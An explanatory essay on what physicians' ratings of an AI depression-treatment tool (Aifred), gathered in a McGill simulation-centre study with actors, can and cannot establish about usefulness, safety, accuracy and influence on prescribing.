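# Testing AI clinical decision tools in simulation centres: what physicians' opinions before deployment can and cannot establish

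## Decision tools, simulation centres and perceived utility

A clinical decision tool, which researchers call a clinical decision support system, is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Older tools apply written rules, such as showing an alert when a doctor orders a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence, usually a statistical model that developers have fitted to the records of past patients. Before such a tool reaches a clinic, its developers may invite physicians to a simulation centre, have them use it with actors who play patients, and then ask them how useful they found it. Hospitals, regulators and developers who have to make decisions about the tool need to know how far they can rely on those answers.

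Physicians might want such help with depression because about two thirds of patients with major depression do not reach remission, the almost complete lifting of symptoms, on their first treatment. This figure comes from *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, a study of a tool named Aifred. Aifred combines Canadian treatment guidelines from 2016, rewritten as steps that software can follow, with a neural network, a model with many adjustable numbers that developers tune until its outputs fit known results. The network uses information about the patient to estimate the probability of remission on each antidepressant.

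Suppose the screen shows 42% beside one drug and 35% beside another (invented figures). The first figure means that about 42 of 100 similar patients who took that drug would reach remission. The physician may still prescribe the second drug because the patient fears a side effect of the first or did badly on a related drug years ago. The consultation can't show whether 42% was a good estimate. One patient's outcome can't show it either, because the estimate allows for both remission and no remission. Checking it requires following many patients for weeks.

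### Inside a simulation centre

A simulation centre is a facility where clinicians can be observed working with simulated patients instead of real ones. It is used mainly for teaching. The rooms look like consulting rooms or hospital bays, and observers watch through one-way mirrors or by camera. In emergency scenarios, the patient is often a mannequin whose pulse and breathing an operator controls from the next room. In consultations, the patient is a standardised patient, an actor trained to present the same case in the same way to every clinician. The actor's script covers the symptoms, the drugs already tried, and the facts to hold back until the physician asks. Afterwards, the physician talks through what happened in a debriefing, which in a research study is also a natural time for questionnaires and interviews.

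*Evidence generation for digital health technologies* (O'Driscoll, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of testing health software by simulation. Researchers can stage scripted scenarios with actors, or give clinicians invented patient cases to work through with the software. An example of the second is a test of NAVIFY Clinical Trial Match, a Roche program that looks for cancer trials a patient could join. Ten clinicians matched five invented patients to trials with the program and five by searching online databases by hand, as they normally would. They finished faster, found more relevant trials and needed less mental effort with the program. The sample was small, and Roche both made the program and funded the publication. But because the clinicians did the same kind of work with and without the program, the researchers could measure a difference as well as collect opinions.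 Whether a simulation yields opinions or measurements depends on what the researchers set up and record, not on where it takes place.

Some simulations involve no clinician. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, software simulates a patient answering questions from an AI decision aid, which then recommends an antidepressant. This tests the aid but cannot show what a physician would think of the recommendation.

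Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a simulation reproduces the features of real practice that matter for the question asked, so the same simulation can have different fidelity for different questions. A quiet mock office with a working computer has high fidelity for testing whether physicians can find a button, but rather low fidelity for testing whether they would bother to open the program at the end of a late-running clinic.

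### Five questions

A physician who says "that was helpful" after the session has answered one of five closely related questions. Each of the other four needs its own data.

Usability is whether the intended users can operate a tool correctly in the time they have. Observers can see much of this directly, including which tasks physicians complete, where they click wrongly and how many minutes of the consultation the program takes up. Physicians can report on it too, though people forget or miss small errors.

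Perceived utility is how useful clinicians say a tool is to them, usually in a rating or an interview. Physicians are the best source for this because their opinion is what is being measured. A physician may also have good reasons for a high rating that have little to do with the accuracy of the advice. For example, a list of drugs with numbers beside them can make it easier to explain the options to a patient, even if the physician would have written the same prescription without it.

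Establishing whether the tool changes decisions is harder, because researchers need to know what clinicians would have decided without it. They can compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, or record each clinician's choice before and after the advice appears. To judge whether a change was an improvement, they also need a reference answer, which is the answer the study counts as correct, set in advance by experts or by a known diagnosis. A reference answer is difficult to set for antidepressants, since several drugs may be reasonable for the same patient. In live practice, researchers often measure the percentage of patients who received the care that guidelines recommend. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled controlled trials that reported changes in such percentages.

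Better decisions should improve patients' health, but they may not, so outcomes have to be measured separately. This means following real patients long enough for the treatment to work or fail, and comparing them with similar patients whose clinicians did not have the tool. Simulations with actors cannot provide these data because the actors do not have the depression being treated. In the rest of this discussion, "demonstrated benefit" means a measured improvement in either decisions or outcomes, relative to a comparison group without the tool.

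Researchers still need to find out how often the tool errs or does harm. They can check its accuracy by comparing its outputs with known results over many cases. For example, if the tool gave each of a thousand patients about a 40% probability of recovery, about four hundred of them should have recovered if its probabilities are accurate. Researchers also need to test for overreliance, which means following a tool's wrong advice when the clinician would otherwise have done better. This requires cases in which researchers know the advice is wrong, because a physician who follows a bad recommendation without noticing may well rate the tool highly.

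### Perceived usefulness as a predictor of use

The practice of asking users how useful they find a program owes much to research on office software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) sought a questionnaire that would predict whether people accept a computer system. According to the underlying theory, the technology acceptance model, people who believe a system is useful and easy to use intend to use it, and that intention leads to use. *Technology Acceptance Model*, a later summary, defines perceived usefulness as the degree to which a person believes that a system "would enhance his or her job performance". Researchers ask physicians nearly the same thing in debriefings.

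Davis developed two six-item scales, one for perceived usefulness and one for perceived ease of use, and tested them in two studies with a total of 152 users and four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at .63 with self-reported current use and .85 with self-predicted future use, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two measures rise in exact step. The correlations for perceived ease of use were .45 and .59, respectively. Davis's analysis also suggested that ease of use may affect use largely by making people find a program more useful.

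These correlations are strong, but each links two answers from the same person, and someone who has just praised a program is likely to predict using it. The model's final outcome is use, and it has no variable for whether the work improved. That is reasonable in a theory of adoption, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to learn whether patients benefit.

Later reviewers examined whether beliefs and intentions predict use. Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, found that the intention to use a system tends to correlate with actual use, while perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use are less likely to. Wu and Du compared different ways of measuring use and concluded that intention is not a good surrogate for use. Beliefs such as usefulness correlated much more closely with intention than with use, and of three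 measures of use, actual use had the weakest correlation with intention. *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use* reports that some studies find that intention influences use and others find that it does not, and attributes part of the disagreement to differences in study design.

Evidence on the use of AI tools in medicine is thin. Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, combined 17 studies containing 18 samples. Intention to use a tool correlated at 0.66 with the belief that it would improve one's performance, which is closely related to Davis's perceived usefulness, and at 0.73 with trust in the tool. The correlation between intention and use was based on only three samples, totalling 478 people. It was 0.85 after a correction for imprecise questionnaires,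 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.00. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, and over many repetitions about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value.

Such a high figure is hard to reconcile with what Wu and Du found. Three samples are too few to overturn the older result, and the clinicians in them were unusual in having access to an AI tool. Dingel and colleagues suggest that few studies measure use because few hospitals have put such tools into practice. Researchers continue to publish surveys of clinicians' intentions. *Investigating Clinicians' Intentions and Influencing Factors* drew on 247 questionnaires and explained 65.8% of the variation in clinicians' intention to use a diagnostic tool, but it also notes that use of decision tools has fallen short of expectations.

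Clinicians' uptake of decision tools was 34.2% across 60 study arms in an earlier meta-analysis cited in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025). The review itself covers 67 studies of tools already installed in hospitals, most of them rule-based rather than AI. Although the tools were running on the hospitals' computers, 52% of the studies used surveys or questionnaires, and 19% analysed data from the system.

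Newton and colleagues also sorted the findings by time since installation. Delays in care and new errors caused by the system appeared only in studies done seven to twelve months after installation, and doubts about the accuracy of the data fed into a tool were rare before then. Different studies looked at different tools, so these findings do not show the same clinicians changing their minds. But the pattern is consistent with people needing time with a tool to find its faults, and a physician in a simulation centre has perhaps an hour or two.

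### The usual order of studies

Developers normally start by running the model on stored records that were not used to fit it, from patients whose outcomes are known, and counting how often it is right. No clinician takes part, so the results measure only the software's accuracy.

Simulation comes next and is often the first time that physicians outside the project use the tool. After it comes a small study in real clinics, with few clinicians and close supervision. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which was written for this stage. Aifred's clinic study had seven physicians and mainly measured whether appointments became longer once they started to use the tool. It is sensible to settle this question of feasibility before a large trial.

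Demonstrating benefit usually requires a large trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive care with or without the tool, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. However, a physician who learns something from a decision tool may later apply it to a patient in the comparison group. Researchers therefore often run a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, to treatment or control.

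Monitoring continues after release, partly because rare errors show up only in large numbers of patients and partly because hospitals change. Newton and colleagues cite two tools that stopped fitting into the daily workflow after the hospital changed related computer systems, one about a year after installation and the other more than five years after.

Many products never go through the whole sequence. Guo, Ashrafian and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges for the evaluation of digital health solutions*, cite a review that found only 24 randomised trials of high-risk decision tools published between 1995 and 2016. They take the low number as a sign that such trials are no longer practicable for software that changes so quickly. O'Driscoll and colleagues add that a trial typically takes five and a half years from enrolment to publication and allows no changes to the product during that time.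 Both teams want a larger role for simulation, and both include or worked with staff of Roche, which sells software of this kind. The difficulty they describe is real, but the shortage of trials could equally mean that nobody required companies to run them, and Kwan and colleagues did find enough controlled trials to pool.

Testing a tool early in simulation has advantages however that dispute is resolved. No patient is at risk if the tool gives bad advice or the physician misreads it. Every physician sees the same case, so if two of them prescribe different drugs, differences between patients cannot explain it, as they nearly always could in a clinic. Researchers can also watch the whole consultation, which in real practice would require the consent of a patient who has come to talk about depression. If half the physicians overlook the remission probabilities, or mistake a 42% chance of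 remission for the chance that the drug will fail, the developers can redesign the screen within weeks. Aifred's developers had physicians try the tool on standardised patients before any clinic used it.

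## The simulation-centre study of a depression treatment tool

Students and alumni of McGill University in Montreal founded Aifred Health, which makes Aifred, in 2017. Twenty physicians tried the tool at McGill's simulation centre, and the research team wrote two papers about the sessions. The first was about how the tool affected the conversation between physician and patient. *Evaluating the Perceived Utility of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Clinical Decision Support System* (Tanguay-Sela, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2021) then reported how useful the physicians had found it. Both papers describe the same 20 physicians, so a finding that appears in both counts only once.

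The team worked with actors so that it could watch physicians use the complete tool before arranging a study with patients. Six psychiatrists had already reviewed a prototype, and other physicians were trying out a version with the AI switched off. With the AI switched on, Aifred counted as a medical device, and the company could use it only in clinical trials and related studies.

According to *Using simulation to accelerate medtech innovation*, a McGill University article from the time of the sessions, the company wanted to know whether clinicians found the tool easy to use, whether they generally agreed with the model, whether the extra features helped them, and how the tool affected their relationship with the patient. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues' main hypothesis was that clinicians would find the tool useful in shared decision-making, where physician and patient settle on a treatment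 together. Their second was that family physicians and psychiatrists would use it differently, because psychiatrists know more about treating depression. None of these aims required a comparison group of physicians working without the tool, and the study didn't include one.

### The first version of the tool

The guidelines built into Aifred came from the Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT). According to *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, this part of the tool compares the patient's depression scores at each visit with thresholds for early response and remission, then displays the matching guideline advice. This is most useful over several months of treatment. The simulated patients came only once, so this part mainly listed suitable first treatments, with their usual doses and a few reminders,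 such as the benefit of combining drugs with psychotherapy.

The AI layer addressed the question of which first-line antidepressant a particular patient should try first. The guidelines list several that work about equally well on average, but offer little help in choosing among them. Aifred's developers trained a neural network on the records of 4,735 patients from five studies of depression treatment. The records contained information from the start of treatment, such as fatigue, physical symptoms and employment status, as well as the drug each patient received and whether the patient reached remission.

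The network could estimate a separate remission probability for each treatment because the treatment was one of its inputs. For a new patient, the software ran the same personal information through the network once for each treatment, changing only the treatment entry. This produced seven probabilities, five for single drugs (escitalopram, citalopram, sertraline, bupropion and venlafaxine) and two for combinations (bupropion with escitalopram, and venlafaxine with mirtazapine). Physicians could prescribe any other treatment in the guidelines, but the software showed no probability for it.

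A button labelled "more" beside each percentage opened a display of the remission rate among all patients in the training data, 34.85%, for comparison. The display also listed up to five facts about the patient that had most influenced the percentage for that drug. These facts could differ from drug to drug and from patient to patient.

Tanguay-Sela and colleagues explain that the developers showed probabilities instead of recommendations to preserve physicians' autonomy. The developers also labelled the AI's predictions clearly so that physicians could decide consciously when to use them. McGill University nevertheless refers to the model's "treatment recommendations", and many physicians would probably read a list of drugs with percentages as recommendations too. The university also describes the tool as helping physicians choose among medication, psychotherapy and other treatments, although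 the network covered only drugs.

Some evidence of how good the probabilities were comes from an earlier, smaller version of the network, which covered four treatments and used data from two of the five studies. Mehltretter, Rollins and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Features Selected by a Deep Learning Model*, list the 17 variables it relied on, including years of education, severity of depression, suicidal thoughts, aches and pains in many parts of the body, and having witnessed a traumatic event. They repeatedly fitted the network to nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth. Its area under the curve, a standard measure, was 0.69. This means that, given a random patient who reached remission and a random patient who did not, the network gives the higher probability to the one who reached remission about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

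That score concerns who will recover, but physicians using Aifred needed to know which drug would give a patient the best chance. This is harder to establish because each patient in the records had taken only one of the treatments. The developers estimated the benefit of following the four-treatment network's recommendations in two ways. If the network's probabilities were correct, giving every patient the drug with the highest predicted chance of remission would raise the remission rate from about 34% to about 46%. The second estimate used the real outcomes of patients who had happened to receive the network's preferred drug, and it showed a gain of about 2.5 percentage points. The seven-treatment version that the physicians used may have done better or worse, but the gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the benefit was when the sessions took place.

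### A session at the centre

The team recruited physicians through email, social media and announcements, and paid them for their time. It hoped for 25, but 20 completed the study. Some physicians could not take part because of clinical duties, and residents, who are doctors still training in their specialty, worried that their departments would not release them. Eleven of the participants worked in psychiatry and nine in family medicine, and six of the 20 were residents. Some of the staff physicians were in their first years of practice, while two had practised for more than two decades. Participants were 24 to 67 years old, and 17 had trained in Quebec.

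Each physician attended one two-and-a-half-hour session in a group of up to six. The research team began with a talk on the current state of depression treatment, the reasons for building an AI tool, the data and type of model behind it, and the model's results so far. The physicians had little prior knowledge of the AI, so most of what they knew about its quality when they rated it came from its developers.

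A research assistant then spent ten minutes teaching each physician to navigate the tool on a laptop. The physicians filled in a questionnaire about their first impressions. Before the consultations, 75% said they would realistically use such a tool for five minutes or less during an appointment.

Three ten-minute consultations followed, in random order. Nine professional actors shared the patient roles during the study. "Jack" was a retired man in his eighties with mild depression. He was sleeping badly, withdrawing from other people and feeling guilty about a past divorce. "Emma" was a professional in her forties with moderate depression. She was agitated and felt guilty about her poor performance at work and her emotional distance from her partner. "Sara" was in her fifties and had lost her job because of severe depression. She moved slowly, was very tired and had come to the doctor because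 friends in her building urged her to.

David Benrimoh, a clinician and Aifred Health's chief science officer, based the three scenarios he wrote on anonymised records from the network's training data. This helped to make the cases realistic, but the network had probably been trained on these patients or very similar ones. The probabilities on the laptop therefore did not test how the model would perform with new patients.

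The physicians understood that each patient had filled in the tool's questionnaires in the waiting room and knew a little about the tool. The answers were already on the laptop, along with the guidelines and the remission probabilities. Researchers suggested that physicians talk to the patient for about five minutes and then use the tool for five, but physicians could divide the time differently or ignore the tool. The laptop stood at a 45-degree angle, partway between physician and patient. The researchers didn't say where to turn it, because they wanted to see whether physicians would share the screen. Research assistants watched through a one-way mirror, listened over an audio link and took notes on prepared forms.

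After each consultation, the physician filled in a questionnaire that included ratings from 1 to 5 for trust in the model and for how much it had helped with the treatment decision. After the third consultation, a research assistant also interviewed the physician for ten minutes. The physician then filled in an anonymous exit questionnaire about the whole experience. The session ended with a surprise ten-question quiz to gauge how well participants already knew the CANMAT guidelines.

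At the end of each testing day, the researchers also asked the actors for their views in a group discussion, without a fixed list of questions, and took notes. The cast sometimes changed from day to day, so daily discussions gave every actor a chance to comment.

### How the physicians rated it

Twelve of the 20 physicians (60%) agreed somewhat or strongly that the model was useful in making treatment decisions. The table includes this rating and the other main ratings from the two papers. For most items, the researchers counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, since each physician accounts for five percentage points.

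| Physician's answer | Number of 20 |
|---|---|
| The treatment page held clinically useful information | 16 (80%) |
| The remission probabilities were reasonable | 14 (70%) |
| The model helped them help patients understand treatment | 14 (70%) |
| It helped improve patients' trust in the treatment | 13 (65%) |
| The model was useful in making treatment decisions | 12 (60%) |
| They trusted the AI to help them choose treatments | 12 (60%) |
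| The tool gave them richer information to discuss with patients | 10 (50%) |
| They would use it for all patients with depression | 10 (50%) |
| It made the interaction less personal or interfered with the interview | 9 (45%) |
| It would save them time | 8 (40%) |

The treatment page got the most approval. Besides the AI's predictions, it showed which treatments the guidelines recommend and the usual dose of each. Four fewer physicians agreed when asked whether the model was useful for decisions. Some of the approval for Aifred may therefore have been for the guidelines and doses, which the tool could have displayed without a neural network.

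Family physicians rated the model's usefulness for decisions more favourably than psychiatrists did. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues suggest that family physicians find depressed patients more of a challenge and may know the guidelines and available drugs less well, which is plausible. But the two groups had only nine and 11 people, and the team ran no significance tests on the ratings because the sample was so small. The body of the paper describes the difference as a possible trend, but the abstract omits that caution.

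Fourteen physicians called the probabilities reasonable, three found them too pessimistic and three too optimistic. These answers show only how well the probabilities matched what the physicians expected.

The results on the conversation with the patient are mixed. Most of the 20 physicians thought the tool helped them build trust, and 14 thought it helped patients understand their treatment. Yet nine reported that it made the interaction feel less personal or interfered with the interview, including at least three of those 14. The team concluded that it had found no major threat to the quality of the interaction. That seems generous when nearly half of the participants reported a problem, though the question combined two complaints, and the answers do not show how many physicians had each one or how much it bothered them. The favourable ratings are also limited because physicians were estimating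 what their patients understood and trusted, and the patients were actors.

Eight physicians thought the tool would save them some time, six expected no difference, and the remaining six gave one of the two lowest ratings. In the questionnaires after individual consultations, the majority answer (61.7%, which fits 37 of the 60 consultations) was that using the tool "took some adjustment" but worked well. Physicians usually got through the application within the ten minutes.

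The two papers differ on how many physicians would use Aifred in future. Both report that half would use it for all their patients with depression. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues report that another 35% would use it only for more severe or treatment-resistant cases (patients whom earlier treatments have not helped). The earlier paper puts this second group at 40% and describes the cases as "more complex" or treatment-resistant. Neither paper explains the difference, which amounts to one physician (seven or eight of the 20). In total, 17 or 18 of the 20 could see themselves using the tool for at least some patients.

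Trust in the model and ratings of how much it helped with the decision both rose over the three consultations. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues chart both changes as a growing share of high ratings and attribute them to familiarity. The observers' notes give this explanation some support, as they describe physicians using the tool more confidently and working it more smoothly into the conversation as the session went on. The cases also came in random order, so the rise cannot be due to one especially suitable patient always coming last. However, the physicians' familiarity with the tool came from only about half an hour of consultations.

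In 48% of cases, physicians prescribed one of the two treatments to which the model had given the highest probabilities. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues take this, together with the interviews, as a sign that physicians saw the tool as an aid and followed their own judgement when they thought it was better. That may be right, but the researchers acknowledge that, with no control group, they cannot know what the physicians would have prescribed without the tool.

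### What interviews and observation added

The interviews help explain the ratings. Research assistants took extensive notes instead of recording the interviews, then sorted the notes, written comments and observations from behind the mirror by theme. Two assistants independently coded the material for each physician. The original nine themes overlapped, so the team reduced them to four.

Of the responses about the tool's effect on treatment decisions, 45% were clearly positive. One physician said it could narrow the choice of drugs to a few good candidates. A quarter of the participants reported no effect. Some trusted their own clinical judgement more than the tool, some saw little difference between the probabilities, and others had already planned to prescribe what the model favoured.

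The size of the differences on the screen mattered to participants. "[A] small difference in percentages is not going to change how I practice", one said. Another would not normally have prescribed a drug in this case, but was now willing to because the percentage was quite high. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues cite this as evidence that physicians were ready to consider the predictions. It is also a reason for some concern, because all seven options were drugs and the tool gave no probability of remission without one. A high percentage could help a physician choose between two antidepressants, but this physician seems to have taken it as evidence that the patient needed an antidepressant, which it could not show.

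Eight of the 20 physicians mentioned being able to explain the reason for a treatment to the patient as a benefit of the tool, in some cases by giving concrete numbers. Smaller groups saw it as a way to save time, to confirm a choice or suggest an alternative, or to have the guidelines in one place. One physician praised it for displaying symptoms over time. Each patient came only once, so no one in the study could have seen it do this, and the physician must have been imagining what it would do in practice.

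Six physicians also wanted to know more about the basis for the model, particularly the data behind its remission probabilities, and two of the six said they would have trusted it more if they had seen more of its reasoning. The developers had included the list of influential variables to meet this kind of need, but one participant trusted the AI less after seeing that it had given weight to a variable the participant did not consider predictive. This is not necessarily a design failure, since a list that only ever raised trust would do little to help physicians spot poor predictions. The study could not establish whether the variable was predictive.

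Four participants said they had only a limited understanding of how the model worked but were still keen to use it in their decisions. Observers noticed that physicians who seemed comfortable with the model were better at explaining it to the patient. Only a quarter of the participants called it "AI" in front of the actors. Others called it "the computer", "the algorithm" or a "new technology", and some described it as a tool that drew on data from many other people. One physician objected to the whole idea, saying that "AI interprets data, but people are not data".

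Many physicians wanted more practice than the ten minutes of training gave them. Several said that in their own clinics they would look at some of the information before the patient came in, to give themselves time to digest it. One had mostly prescribed the usual drugs because the tool was new to them, and expected to try others after using it regularly. If this was common, the 48% might have been higher with more training, and the ratings might have changed too. The team planned longer training and more information about the model for its next studies.

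The most practical finding was that the actors seemed to accept the tool more readily when a physician turned the laptop towards them and went through the results with them, which they described as the physician "inviting them in". A questionnaire for physicians would probably have missed this, because a physician who kept the screen to themselves had no reason to mention it. The actors also stressed ordinary skills such as warmth and the ability to involve patients in their own care. The team inferred from this that the effect of a new technology may depend on how good the clinician already is at building rapport.

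The evidence for the "inviting in" finding is informal, drawn from group conversations and observers' notes. The researchers did not report how many physicians turned the screen or compare the actors' scores for those who did and those who didn't. But turning a laptop is easy, so the developers could reasonably add it to their training on this evidence, as they intended to.

### Funding, interests and conclusions

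Aifred Health supplied the software and paid both the participants and the research assistants. The assistants trained, observed and interviewed the physicians, and coded their comments. A physician who criticised the tool in the interview was therefore speaking to someone the company paid, although the exit questionnaire was anonymous.

Aifred Health gained the use of the simulation centre and the actors through the Hakim Family Prize, a clinical innovation competition at McGill in which it won second place. McGill University says the award gave the company access to the centre's facilities and expertise. A grant from the Canadian government's Youth Employment Program supported Myriam Tanguay-Sela's work on the study. The paper on perceived utility also lists funding from the National Research Council of Canada, the Quebec government and other public programmes.

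Five of the authors, including Benrimoh, disclosed that they held shares in Aifred Health and were its founders, directors or employees. Tanguay-Sela worked for the company and held stock options. Three academic authors sat on its scientific advisory board and had received payments or options, and several other authors had worked for the company or received money from it. Such arrangements are normal in early tests of a new medical product, since few people outside the company have a reason to fund the tests. But they mean that the people who designed the questions and interpreted the answers stood to gain if physicians liked the tool.

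Tanguay-Sela and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They conclude that physicians found the system useful in shared decision-making, that family physicians found it most useful, and that physicians are "able and willing to use this kind of tool". They name the small sample, the brief training and the artificial setting among the limitations, and leave the tool's effect on patients' health to clinical trials. The earlier paper warns that satisfaction with a tool does not necessarily lead to better outcomes for patients, and that physicians' impressions of how it would affect their practice might not hold once they used it in a clinic.

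Tanguay-Sela and colleagues write that no simulation can show whether clinicians would adopt the tool in real practice and keep using it. They planned to follow physicians and their patients over several visits in real clinics, and then run a randomised trial of the tool's effectiveness and safety.

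## What the answers of twenty physicians can support

Twelve of the 20 physicians who tried Aifred with actors agreed that its model was useful in making treatment decisions. Twenty physicians can supply very little of the evidence needed for most of the conclusions a hospital might draw from this result. The hospital might conclude that most physicians would find the tool useful, that it is safe, that its remission probabilities are accurate, or that it changes what physicians prescribe, and these conclusions need different kinds of evidence.

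### How far the true figure could be from 60%

If the research team had picked its 20 physicians at random from everyone who might use Aifred, a second random group would probably have given a slightly different answer, say 10 or 14 in favour instead of 12. The Wilson interval, a common confidence interval for percentages from small samples, accounts for this chance variation. For 12 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the true share of physicians who would find the model useful could be well under half or more than three quarters.

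Two of the results point to a majority despite the small sample. Sixteen physicians found clinically useful information on the treatment page, which gives an interval of 58% to 92%. Seventeen or 18 could see themselves using the tool for at least some patients, and the interval starts at 64% even if the number was 17. But nine physicians reported that the tool made the consultation less personal or interfered with the interview, and that interval, 26% to 66%, includes 50%.

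Halving the width of these ranges requires about four times as many participants. A survey would need roughly 370 physicians to estimate a figure near 60% to within five percentage points.

Comparisons between specialties are weaker still. If seven of the nine family physicians and five of the 11 psychiatrists had rated the model useful, the gap would be 32 percentage points. These counts are invented, but they add up to the real total of 12. Even if the specialties did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues call for larger studies to replicate their trends.

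The intervals also account only for random sampling error. The physicians were volunteers, and people who answer an announcement about an AI study probably like AI more than the average physician does. Recruiting 370 such volunteers would narrow the intervals without removing any such bias.

### What an absence of harm would mean

Suppose observers had watched all 60 consultations for harmful errors, such as a physician choosing an unsafe drug because of the tool, and seen none. How reassuring this would be depends on the number of independent cases.

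If an error occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance that one case passes without it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent cases all pass without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, at least one error would have turned up more than 95% of the time. For 60 cases the formula gives 4.9%, or about one harmful error in every 20 consultations, which is far too many for a tool that a clinic might use with hundreds of patients a year. And 60 is the largest sample size that could be used here, because it treats every consultation as independent.

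| What counts as one case | n | Highest rate compatible with no errors | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultation | 60 | 4.9% | How often does something go wrong by accident, such as a software crash? |
| A physician | 20 | 13.9% | How many physicians would misunderstand the tool? |
| A patient whose data the model scored | 3 | 63% | For how many patients does the model give a bad estimate? |

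A physician who misunderstands the percentages in the first consultation will probably misunderstand them in the other two, so the three consultations supply little more information than one. Many human errors lie between the first two rows. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of cases as 60 / (1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between consultations by the same physician. If r is 0.5, the 60 consultations provide as much information as 30 independent ones, and the highest compatible rate is 9.5%.

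The last row is the one that applies to the neural network's accuracy. Each simulated patient's answers were already in the software, so every physician who saw "Jack" saw the same estimates. Twenty physicians seeing those estimates still test the network only once. A model that was badly wrong for 63% of patients would have about a 5% chance of making no such error in three cases.

The formula also gives the number of cases a test needs. Testers need about 299 independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that affects 1% of patients, and nearly 3,000 for an error that affects one patient in a thousand. To test the model, these would have to be different patients, since testers would learn almost nothing new about it by playing one script 299 times. They would need many more cases to estimate how often the error happens.

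All of this assumes that somebody would recognise the error. The actors took no drugs, so side effects and dangerous interactions could not appear, no matter how many consultations took place. However, the team never presented the sessions as a test of safety and planned to assess safety in later clinical studies.

### Whether the probabilities were right

An actor played "Emma," a patient with depression, so there could be no treatment outcome to compare with the chance of remission on sertraline that Aifred predicted for her.

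The physicians' opinions cannot replace that result. The 14 who called the probabilities reasonable could compare them only with their own expectations. A physician who has learned that about a third of patients reach remission on their first drug will probably find most figures between 30% and 45% reasonable. If the program had displayed the average rate of 35% for every drug and every patient, as many physicians might have called its probabilities reasonable, although it would not have helped them choose a drug.

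The other six split evenly between "too pessimistic" and "too optimistic", although they had all seen figures for the same three patients. At least three of them must have been wrong about the overall level, and the study cannot show which ones. The ratings are of some use for catching absurd predictions. If the software had given a patient with severe depression a 95% chance of remission, some of the 20 physicians would surely have objected.

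Looking up what happened to the real patients behind the scenarios would not help either. Their records came from the network's training data, so a match would show only that the network could reproduce results its developers had already given it.

Properly checking such predictions takes many patients. The invented screen showed a 42% chance of remission beside one drug and 35% beside another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would have to randomly assign about 750 similar patients to each drug. Checking a model's probabilities against stored records is easier, but it still requires the outcomes of hundreds of patients.

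### What the tool caused

The physicians chose one of the model's top two treatments 48% of the time, compared with the 29% expected from picking at random among the seven treatments that had a probability. This difference doesn't show that the tool increased agreement, because physicians don't pick at random. They have favourite first-line drugs, and the model may have ranked the same drugs highly. Without the tool, they might have agreed with the model 30% of the time, or 48%, or even 55% if some of them had avoided a drug because the tool promoted it.

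Tanguay-Sela and colleagues defend the lack of a control group by saying that their main purpose was to establish ease of use and perceived utility. This is a fair defence of the design, but it also means that the 48% should not be used as evidence that the tool does or does not influence physicians.

Dividing the participants into two groups would have yielded too few prescriptions to distinguish 48% agreement from 30%. That comparison needs about 110 independent prescriptions in each group, and ten physicians seeing three patients each would have produced only 30. It would have been easier to ask each physician to write down a choice before the percentages appeared and again afterwards. This would have shown directly how many prescriptions changed, though physicians might have stuck to their first choice because they had written it down.

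The rise in trust over the three consultations is similarly hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to growing familiarity with the tool, but the physicians were also getting used to the actors, the room and the ten-minute limit. They may also have warmed to the staff, or felt that their third rating should be higher than their first.

None of these explanations involves the quality of the predictions. Between the first consultation and the third, no physician learned whether any prediction had come true, so the design can't rule out that trust would have risen in the same way if the percentages had been wrong. The researchers suggest that future studies test whether greater familiarity leads to more trust. It would be more useful to test whether trust rises when the predictions are good and falls when they are bad.

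### The wish to please and the power of expectation

Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal to participants what a researcher hopes to find. The physicians at McGill encountered many such cues, from the opening talk about the tool to the interviews with assistants paid by the company.

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how strongly such cues can sway people. In Bangalore, India, an interviewer showed 200 men the same short music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better. She mentioned that one phone used her own new video player. 103 men preferred hers, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 among those with a preference. The ratio was 5 to 1 when a foreign researcher questioned auto rickshaw drivers through a translator.

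In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made the interviewer's video visibly worse. Ten of 50 students at an elite scientific institute still chose it, compared with one of 50 when the interviewer did not associate herself with either phone.

The physicians probably resemble the students more than the drivers, since they had at least as much social standing as the assistants who questioned them. With identical videos, the students' ratio was 2.3 to 1 for the foreign interviewer and 1.7 to 1 for the local one, and the second result could have been due to chance. But even a modest bias matters in a group of 20. If three of the 12 physicians who called the model useful did so out of politeness, only nine of the 20 (45%) actually found it useful.

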